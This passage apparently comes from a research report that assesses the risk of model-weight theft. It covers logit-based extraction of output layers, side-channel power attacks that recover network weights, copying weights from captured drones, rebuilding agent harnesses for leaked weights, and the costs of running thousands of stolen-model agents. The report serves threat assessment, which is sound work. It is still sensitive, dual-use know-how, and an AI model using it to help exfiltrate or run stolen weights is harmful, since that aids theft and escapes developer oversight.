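The layers before the output matrix do all the computation that makes the final hidden list useful. Someone who recovered that matrix perfectly for gpt-oss-120b would still be missing all 36 layers, and so would be far from having a model that runs (level 1).

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, because the calculations below it are nonlinear. Existing attacks can recover whole networks from their outputs only when the networks are small and simple. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the outputs don't contain enough information to recover the layer below. In a toy network, Khilar could vary one matrix of that layer in 1,792 of the 2,048 possible independent ways without changing any output, because the inputs had no component in the directions those changes affected.

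A thief doesn't need to recover weights that have no effect on the output, and could use any set of weights that gave the same answers as the original. The obstacle is finding even one such set for a large model, and Khilar's argument doesn't show how hard that is.

The hidden dimension, d, gives a rough indication of a model's size. In a standard transformer without experts, each layer has roughly 12 × d² weights, so a model with d = 4,096 and 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who discovered the same leak independently, estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden dimension of about 4,096, and inferred from this that it probably used about 7 billion weights per token.

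That estimate is less certain than the ones OpenAI confirmed. The raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues reduced it to 4,096 because corrupted outputs would have inflated the count and developers traditionally choose powers of two. But babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and gpt-oss-120b has one of 2,880, neither of which is a power of two. The measured range also includes 4,608, which is 36 × 128 and a plausible width.

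Even a correct hidden dimension is a poor guide to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, though it roughly indicates the computation per token. Both gpt-oss models have a hidden dimension of 2,880, but one has 21 billion weights and the other has 117 billion, because the larger model has more layers and many more experts.

The outputs may be more useful to someone who already has leaked weights. A model's logits lie in the space defined by its output matrix, and Finlayson and colleagues found that even successive saved versions of one small model had distinguishable spaces. Someone with leaked weights could therefore check whether they match the version the developer is currently selling, if the interface returns enough probabilities.

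### Copying the storage of a captured device

Drones, cars and robots can't always rely on a network connection, so many store their models on board. Someone who captures one of these machines also gets the weights, but may not be able to read them.

If the weights are in ordinary files on an unencrypted drive, the captor can copy them exactly by copying the drive, without calculating any of them. The copy is also more complete than most leaks, because a device that works offline must contain the inference software, the configuration and the code that connects the model to its cameras and motors. The captor would start with a running model (level 1) and perhaps a complete working agent (level 3), but would lack the training data, practice environments and recipe. The weights may be a version the manufacturer compressed to fit the device.

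Encryption makes the files on the drive unreadable without a key. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key and the readable weights must both exist somewhere in the machine. A careful manufacturer keeps them in protected hardware such as a secure enclave. The captor must then break that protection or infer the weights from side channels, which are physical traces of the computation. The rest of this section covers inference from side channels, which is far harder than copying a drive.

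### Weights from power use

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from image-recognition networks by measuring electromagnetic signals from NVIDIA Jetson devices, small computers that run models in robots and other machines. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), this took about 15 million measurements over 10 days, and the attacker had to know the architecture and choose the inputs.

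Three members of that team have since co-written a much more pessimistic paper. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) say that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, usually from the first layers of small networks, or assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights. Qaiss and colleagues tried to recover whole networks.

The method comes from code-breaking. A network multiplies each weight w by an input x and adds the result to a running total z:

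zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢ × xᵢ

When the processor replaces the old total with the new one, some of the stored bits flip, and each flip uses a little power. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records the power use each time as a trace. For every possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would flip on each input, then keeps the value whose predictions best fit the traces. The attacker can use that weight to calculate the next running total, then move on to the next weight and eventually the next layer.

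Qaiss and colleagues simulated the traces instead of measuring a device. Each simulated trace contained the exact number of flipped bits, which is better information than any real attacker could get. They also assumed the attacker knew the architecture. The networks classified small photographs into ten categories. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the copy was as accurate as the original. The table includes AES, a standard encryption method, for comparison.

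| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 bytes of key | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The failed attempt on ResNet-18 had already cost more than $5,000 in computing. VGG-11 has almost as many weights, so the number of layers seems to matter more than the number of weights.

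Side channels have been more successful at revealing architecture. Qaiss and colleagues cite work that identified layer types, activation functions and other settings from physical measurements. Some of these settings aren't recorded in weight files, so measurements of a running machine could help someone who has the weights but not the code.

### Depth, rounding and noise

Weights in later layers are harder to recover because an image classifier discards information as it reduces varied photographs to one of ten labels. The inputs to later layers become more alike, and many of them are zero. The attacker can distinguish two candidate values for a weight only on inputs where the two values would flip different numbers of bits. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never changes the total, so the attacker can't measure its effect.

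Qaiss and colleagues made far fewer errors in the deep layers when they used real photographs instead of random pixels as inputs. For VGG-11, 40,000 traces were enough only after they chose, for each weight, the part of the image that gave the most varied inputs.

They conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. The results clearly show steep growth, but they don't establish an exact law. In VGG-11, the second layer needed about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed about 320,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Either the growth slowed or the copy's later layers didn't need to be very accurate.

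Rounding also hides weights. These networks use 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant decimal digits. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker is comparing the weights 0.5 and 0.500488, which are adjacent 16-bit numbers. Between 8 and 16, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so the processor stores both totals as 8.5, and no measurement of that step could distinguish the two weights. If the total were 1,024, the spacing would be 1, and adding a product of 0.3 would leave the total unchanged.

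Such collisions occurred for about half of the inputs at the second weight in a sum, and for nearly all inputs at weights late in a long sum. AES doesn't have this problem because it works with whole numbers and scrambles them thoroughly, so a small error in the key greatly changes the result.

But an error that rounding hides during the attack is usually harmless, because rounding also hides it when the copied network runs. A working copy is therefore much easier to make than an exact one. For the eight-layer network, 5,000 perfect traces were enough to match its accuracy, but even 150,000 didn't recover every weight exactly.

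Noise is the larger obstacle in practice. The researchers added random errors to the simulated bit counts for the eight-layer network. When the errors had a standard deviation of 4 bits, recovering a working copy took about 200,000 traces. At 8 bits it took about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 weren't enough. They estimated realistic noise at 850 bits, the level at which their simulation matched BarraCUDA's success rate. A 16-bit number can have at most 16 flipped bits, so noise at that level overwhelms the signal.

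They then attacked EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier, with realistic noise and 12.24 million traces. The attack recovered exactly 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights and 1.74 per cent of the second layer's, compared with about 86 and 76 per cent respectively in the run that reproduced BarraCUDA's conditions. That run used random weights and supplied the correct preceding values at each step, so its success depended heavily on favorable conditions. Exact matches are a strict measure, because a copy can work with weights that are only close, but a second layer that is almost entirely wrong provides little basis for recovering the rest of the model.

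Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to work on large language models, and point out that GPT-3 has 96 layers. They are probably right about frontier models with 16-bit weights, but the case is less clear for small models that run on devices. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and a language model may not narrow its information in the same way. Models on small devices also often use whole-number arithmetic to save memory and power. Qaiss and colleagues say this might make the attack easier, but they didn't test it.

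### Retraining from the early layers

A failed extraction can still recover the early layers accurately. The attacker can tell where the method breaks down because the best candidate for each weight no longer fits much better than the others. In tests on three networks, Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, gave the rest new random weights and trained each network on up to 50,000 labelled photographs, stopping when it came within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. For all three, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of photographs needed.

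The saving is worth little in this case because the photographs are public, and anyone could train a ResNet-18 on them from scratch for a few dollars, far less than the cost of the failed extraction. Partial recovery would be more valuable if the manufacturer had trained its model on data that an outsider couldn't collect, such as years of recordings from its own vehicles. Even then, the attacker would need some suitable data to train the missing layers.

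The retrained copies could also help find images that fool the original network. Qaiss and colleagues made small changes to photographs that caused a copy to misclassify them, then showed the altered photographs to the original. These fooled the original more often when the copy had taken more layers from it. For someone who has captured one drone and expects to meet others like it, a copy that helps find the model's mistakes could be more useful than one that can fly a drone.

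## Turning a model into a working agent without the original software

A leak of a language model's weights may not include the harness, the software that lets the model work as an agent. The holder would then have to write or download a substitute. It would differ from the original in many small ways, and published tests show roughly how much such differences matter.

### One step of an agent's work

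Barbaste and colleagues reproduce the loop of mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the eleven harnesses in their study. It keeps a list of messages, which at the start holds only the standing instructions and the task. Each step has six parts:

1. Assemble the context. mini-SWE-agent simply takes the whole list of messages.
2. Call the model and add its reply to the list.
3. Find the tool request in the reply. mini-SWE-agent offers only one tool, so the request is always a shell command.
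4. Run the command.
5. Add the command's output to the list.
6. Stop if the model has signalled that it is finished, or if the run has reached a limit on steps, cost or time. Otherwise, start again.

Production harnesses do the same six things but have much more code for handling failures. For example, a model's reply may be cut off at the maximum length. A tool request at the end of such a reply can look complete when it isn't, so a command to delete one folder might become a command to delete the folder above it. The open-source harness Pi therefore does not run any tool request from a reply that hit the limit. Claude Code runs several file searches at once but makes edits one at a time. Google's Gemini CLI stops a run after five identical tool calls. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, prompts the model to continue if it stops after changing code without checking the result.

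### Generic functions and trained habits

Most of this is ordinary programming that works with any model. The rest depends on formats and habits that the model learned in training.

| Function | Works with any model | May depend on training |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the context | Collecting instructions, files and history | Prompt layout, and whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt |
| Call the model | Sending the text, retrying after errors | Sampling settings and maximum reply length |
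| Find the tool request | Checking it against the list of tools | The syntax of a request and the names of the tools |
| Run the tool | Starting programs, reading and writing files | The way the model describes a change to a file |
| Store the result | Saving output | The layout of results and of summaries |
| Decide whether to continue | Limits on steps, time and repetition | The signal that ends the model's turn |

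Public harnesses contain a lot of this model-specific knowledge. The coding agent Aider supports 13 ways to describe a file change and picks one according to the model. OpenCode, another open-source agent, has nine base prompts for different model families. Hermes adds reminders to use tools when it runs GPT, Gemini or Qwen models, but not when it runs Claude. None of these harnesses would have settings for an unreleased model, so its holder would have to start from those for the most closely related public model. Some of the knowledge has also moved out of the software users install. Codex now downloads its prompt for each model from OpenAI's servers and keeps a bundled copy only as a fallback.

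How much performance a model loses in a mismatched harness depends on how narrowly the developer trained it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points when moved to another. The base models varied far less between harnesses. A company that sells its model to other developers has a reason to make it work in many harnesses, because its customers write their own. Cursor's Composer 2 is closer to the fine-tuned models in the study, since Cursor trained it in the harness that its customers use.

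### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A recent test of an OpenAI model shows how much a harness can affect performance when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

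These are Astra's best scores in each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The gap is just as clear when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
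| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. It also cost less at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per test, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

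OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July, for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so ARC Prize's harness ran GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions it had not been trained for.

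OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize then ran Astra itself and found an even larger gap in percentage points. The cause of the gap is less certain, because ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of the adapter's features. Compaction or some other part of the adapter probably accounts for much of it, since the scores still differed by 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep.

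OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so most of the apparent jump came from the new model and the rest from the new harness.

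This result is less discouraging than it looks for someone who holds the weights. OpenAI hides the reasoning from its customers, but anyone running the weights on their own machines would see every token and could keep all the reasoning in the prompt. They would need to know to do this, because OpenAI's published rule for gpt-oss is to remove reasoning from earlier turns. A rebuilder who applied that rule to a model like GPT-5.6 Sol might recreate the fault OpenAI found. Trying both ways would take only a few test runs.

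### METR's comparison with commercial agents

METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, found no such gap on longer technical tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. METR normally uses its own general-purpose harnesses, and critics suspected that these made the models look worse than they were.

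METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop like the one above. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and more copies compare the proposals. METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

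Some of the habits METR saw in the commercial harnesses make sense only when a person is watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, concluded at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's tasks run without human input, so the comparison may understate how well these products work for their usual customers.

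To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR quadrupled its budget to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. A more serious limitation is that METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using the Codex harness. Both models it tested date from 2025.

### One open-weight model in several harnesses

Open-weight models show the same pattern on coding benchmarks. Liu and Han ran each of seven models in three harnesses, including Claude Code, on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a harder benchmark of the same kind and ran three open-weight models on its 642 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The SWE-bench Verified scores exclude the 45 tasks that would take a person longest. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

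| Model | Benchmark | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 69.7 | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | – | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | – | 97.5 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
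| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | – | 89.9 | 91.6 | 84.1 |

Most of these differences are small, and some are due to chance. Agents make random choices, so the same model in the same harness solves different tasks each time. On the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that repeating an identical run altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks. Changing the harness also altered 13 per cent, and changing the model altered 26 per cent. Researchers who run each harness only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the harness.

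Qwen3.8-27B's low score in OpenCode is probably a real effect of how OpenCode handles long replies. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on 73 of the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

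OpenCode isn't a worse harness in general. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the much larger set of remaining tasks, their scores differed by less than two points. A rebuilder therefore can't pick the best harness from a public ranking and should test several on the model they have.

The choice of agent software can affect cost more than performance. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 solved slightly more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi, but used twice as many tokens per solved task (2.6 million versus 1.3 million).

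### Why the gap varies so much

The biggest difference between ARC-AGI-3 and the coding tests is probably where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent that loses its reasoning for changing a file can reopen the file, check the change history and rerun the tests. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules the model has inferred are stored only in its reasoning and notes. If the harness discards these, the model needs extra actions to infer the rules again, which lowers its score.

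Context window size matters for the same reason. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens. Someone running a large model on modest hardware might have to use a short window, and would depend more on the harness than the coding comparisons suggest. But even a crude harness can be good enough. mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hardest tasks ended because the history no longer fit, but the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

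Some large gaps in scores come from faults in the connection between the parts. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with the full one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 per cent when testers moved it from SWE-agent, a harness for software work, to a general-purpose one, and that GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent. The paper acknowledges that such public data can't show which component is responsible.

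Faults of this kind can hurt a first attempt but are often fixable, as the repairs to Kimi K2's tool calls showed. A rebuilder can also look for many of them before running the leaked model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness tended to fail in its own way, largely regardless of the model. OpenCode's runs, for example, tended to idle until time ran out, a weakness that a rebuilder could find and fix using any public model.

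The small gaps in coding may also understate how much performance is lost with a substitute harness. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95 per cent of the tasks, which left little room for any harness to improve the results. Dan and colleagues warn that models may have memorized fixes from the public projects behind the benchmark. Memorization would make the choice of harness matter less, so the gap could be larger on private code that was not in any model's training data.

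### Public substitutes and the Claude Code exposure

Anyone can download a capable harness. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied are open source, and their paper includes a working minimal harness of 90 lines. Most of the extra code in the larger products handles safety, the user interface and extensions. Prompt formats are often public too. OpenAI published one with gpt-oss, and a developer that sells a closed model has to document how customers' software should describe tools and return results. That documentation leaves out the markers that the developer's servers insert.

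The developers' own harnesses may have a modest advantage. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, says that companies' self-reported scores are 2 to 4 per cent above the best open-source results for the same generation of Claude and Gemini models. It attributes the gap to prompts, extra computing and choosing among several attempts, all of which a rebuilder could also use at some expense.

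Anthropic accidentally published internal code for Claude Code, its agent harness, and confirmed the release on March 31, 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Version 2.1.88 of the package that users install contained a source map, a file that lets a reader recover the original code from the scrambled published program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) credits the discovery to security researcher Chaofan Shou, who announced it on X. Within hours, people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories.

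The exposed code comprised nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it included the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and its execution logic. Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. (It dates the faulty package to March 30, so Anthropic may have published it the day before Shou found it.)

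This was the reverse of a weight leak, because the public got the harness without the model. The code is useful for seeing how a leading company solves particular problems, and Barbaste and colleagues analyzed Claude Code from a circulated copy of its source. But it would probably add little for someone who had Claude's weights and wanted to use them for ordinary coding tasks. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set, Claude Code scored about two points higher than both, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without the shell, and in a release from a year earlier. Each version came within one task of the normal result.

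A holder who wanted something better than a public harness could have a model improve one. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 revised the Claude Code harness over four rounds for LongCat-2.0, a model from a different company. It used three optimization tasks and changed only the standing instructions and a few automatic checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other optimization tasks. The revised harness also raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.03, but gave no clear gain on unrelated kinds of work.

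### Parts that are harder to replace

Multi-agent coordination is the most complicated part of a modern harness. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes Claude Code's experimental agent teams, in which a lead agent assigns work from a shared list and the other agents message one another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a larger arrangement in Anthropic's agent software, in which the model writes a script that can start up to 1,000 sub-agents, 16 at a time. The engine behind it was not open source as of July 2026.

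The basic machinery isn't secret, though. Codex gives each sub-agent a mailbox, and Hermes coordinates its workers through a shared database. Claude Code could also start sub-agents in METR's comparison, and Opus 4.5 did no better with it than with a plain loop. What remains unknown is whether a model that learned to work in its developer's kind of team would do as well in a different one, especially with hundreds of agents. (Running that many would also need a lot of computing power.)

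Private tools are harder to copy. A harness describes each tool to the model in a few lines, but the tool may be a service on the developer's computers, such as an internal search engine, a simulator or a database of past experiments. Copying the description doesn't give access to the service. A strong model can write some replacements. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. But it couldn't recreate a company's private data this way, or give itself permission to use the company's systems. The harness comparisons above all used public tools, so they don't measure the effect of losing private ones.

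A weight leak may also not include accumulated memory, such as the notes Claude Code keeps between sessions. Li and colleagues tested the value of such notes by having seven models write down lessons from one task and then use them on others. The change in score, again on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 0.021 for LongCat-2.0. DeepSeek's notes stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes. When it used them, the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

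Both models did worse with each other's notes than with their own. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 with its own notes and lost 0.012 with LongCat's, while LongCat lost 0.021 with its own and 0.049 with GLM-5.2's. This suggests that someone with the original weights but no notes would do better to let the model write new ones than to borrow another system's. The model would relearn general lessons like DeepSeek's after some practice tasks, but it would not recover years of notes about one company's software. A thief with other uses for the model might not need those notes.

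### A two-by-two test

To measure what a missing harness costs, a researcher needs to run two models in two harnesses on the same tasks. The original model in its original harness gives a score A, and the original model in a substitute harness gives a score B. The share of performance lost with the harness is

L = (A − B) / A

A substitute model scores C in the original harness and D in the substitute. These two scores show whether the harness suits its own model in particular:

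I = (A − B) − (C − D)

If I is close to zero, the original harness gives both models about the same advantage. If it is large and positive, the original harness helps its own model more than it helps the other.

Li and colleagues published enough data to fill all four cells. They gave agents 36 long tasks in research and optimization, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and ran each combination three times. Claude Code is the original harness for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenCode is a substitute. Weighting their category scores by the number of tasks gives these averages:

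| | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A = 0.739 | B = 0.736 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | C = 0.587 | D = 0.632 |

Opus scored 0.4 per cent lower on average in OpenCode than in Claude Code, its own harness, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing Opus with Kimi lowered the score by 21 per cent in Claude Code and 14 per cent in OpenCode. The value of I is about 0.05, so Claude Code seems to suit Opus better than Kimi, though this rests on three runs per task. The effect of changing the harness also varied by type of work. On four GPU programming tasks, Opus scored 8 per cent lower in OpenCode.

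For other models, the loss in performance depended on the substitute harness. Kimi scored 0.642 in its developer's own harness and lost about 1.5 per cent in OpenCode but 9 per cent in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 0.682 in its native harness, Codex, and lost less than 1 per cent in OpenCode and about 3 per cent in Claude Code. A rebuilder who picked a poor substitute could lose several times as much performance as one who tried a few alternatives.

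Liu and Han's experiment also fills all four cells, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the original model and any of the others as the substitute. METR filled only the top row, A and B, for each of its two models. If the Provider Adapter counts as the original harness, ARC Prize filled the same row for Astra. The share lost was 36 per cent at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent could serve as D in that test, but C is missing because OpenAI measured Sol's improved score only on the public games.

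All of these experiments substitute another intact model. After a partial leak, the substitute would be a damaged or imperfectly rebuilt copy of the original, and nobody has published all four scores for such a copy. Tests of pruned models come closest, but they compare models, not harnesses. The "original" harnesses are also products that anyone can install. If a developer has a better one for its own staff, with private tools and long-running teams of agents, no published test includes it.

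## Running the model and improving it

A rebuilt agent that uses a large model needs expensive machines. Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because its weights are public. The French company Mistral AI released them on October 29, 2026, three weeks after it opened a preview of the model. Mistral says the model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Other sources give 52 billion active weights, counting the token table and the output layer, according to Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*.

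### One agent for one day

At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the model would take up 525 gigabytes:

1.05 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 525 × 10⁹ bytes

The official 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, or 4.65 bits per weight, because the format also stores a scale for each small group of weights and Mistral probably kept some weights at higher precision. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the company asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 processors to run this file. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so four of them leave about 110 gigabytes free.

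Most of that space goes to the agent's context. The software keeps the keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The memory needed for each token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

In gpt-oss-120b, 18 layers attend to the whole text, so each token takes 2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes, or about 37 kilobytes. If Mistral Large 4 needs 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with a history of 50,000 tokens would use 5 gigabytes, and one that filled the model's million-token window would use about 105 gigabytes, nearly all the free memory.

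Memory also limits speed, because the processors must read all the active weights to produce a token. Mistral Large 4 has about 30 gigabytes of active weights, and four B200s can together read about 32 terabytes a second, so a lone agent could get at most about 1,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, which covers models of about the same size, includes results at 143 tokens a second per user with only about two requests running at once.

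An agent also spends time waiting for its tools. Suppose it calls the model 4,000 times in 24 hours, or once every 22 seconds. Each call produces 500 tokens, which takes 10 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and each tool returns 1,000 tokens. The history averages 50,000 tokens. On Mistral's own service, the day would cost about $21:

| Tokens | Millions per day | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
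| Output | 2 | $2.10 | $4.20 |
| New input | 4 | $0.70 | $2.80 |
| History, reread from storage | 200 | $0.07 | $14.00 |
| Total | 206 | | $21.00 |

The first two prices come from Lautier, and the third is from Mistral's preview. Mistral's documentation also lists prices twice as high, apparently the rates before a discount, so the same day might later cost $42.

Renting the machines costs far more. The cloud company Nebius set its price for a B200 at $8.50 an hour from October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, four B200s cost $816 a day. Someone who had the weights and rented four B200s to run a single agent would pay 39 times as much as a customer without the weights.

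A large desktop computer is cheaper. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff ran the model on one Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, writing 2 million tokens takes 37 hours, so the agent would fall well behind the one in the example.

The 4-bit file doesn't fit on this machine either, so the user would need a more compressed copy. Unsloth, which makes such copies, measured how often each one ranks the same next token first as the original does. They matched 97.8 per cent of the time for a 605-gigabyte copy, 95.6 per cent at 378 gigabytes and 90.6 per cent at 233 gigabytes, so the smallest copy's top-ranked token differs from the original's about once in every eleven tokens. Many of these differences must be harmless, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways,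 but the test doesn't measure whether the copy would finish a long task.

### A thousand agents and thirty thousand

Agents are much cheaper to run when they share a server. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory. Loading the weights leaves 830 gigabytes, enough for 166 histories of 5 gigabytes each.

Speed sets a similar limit. SemiAnalysis calculates that running Kimi K2.5 at 63 tokens a second per user costs $0.13 per million tokens when a B200 costs $1.73 an hour, which means each chip processes about 3,700 tokens a second. One in nine of those tokens was output, so eight chips would generate about 3,300 output tokens a second. The agent in the example generates 23 a second on average, so the eight chips could support about 140 agents. Long histories slow the chips down, so 100 agents per server is a reasonable guess.

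| Agents | B200s | Rent per day | Rent per year | Same work on Mistral's service, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $816 | $0.3 million | $21 |
| 1,000 | 80 | $16,300 | $6 million | $21,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,400 | $490,000 | $179 million | $630,000 |

The last row uses roughly the number of agents Anthropic said in September 2026 it had running at once on one internal platform. The cost in that row isn't an estimate of Anthropic's bill, because Anthropic's models may be much larger and its agents may be idle more of the time.

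These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A closed model with five times as many active weights would need roughly five times the processing. GPU rents also change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on November 28. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that B200 rents had risen 120 per cent since January.

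Even so, the three scales have different likely users. A determined hobbyist could run one slow agent at home, and a small company could afford to rent four chips. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could run a thousand agents, though a thief would have to put the stolen weights on somebody else's computers or buy 80 chips.

Running thirty thousand agents would require the resources of a government, a large technology company or a serious AI developer. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA chips, and a company like it would have to give up nearly two-thirds of a cluster that size. The agents would still need only a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. Thirty thousand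 agents would write about 700,000 a second, or 0.14 per cent of the lower figure.

### The developer's price and speed

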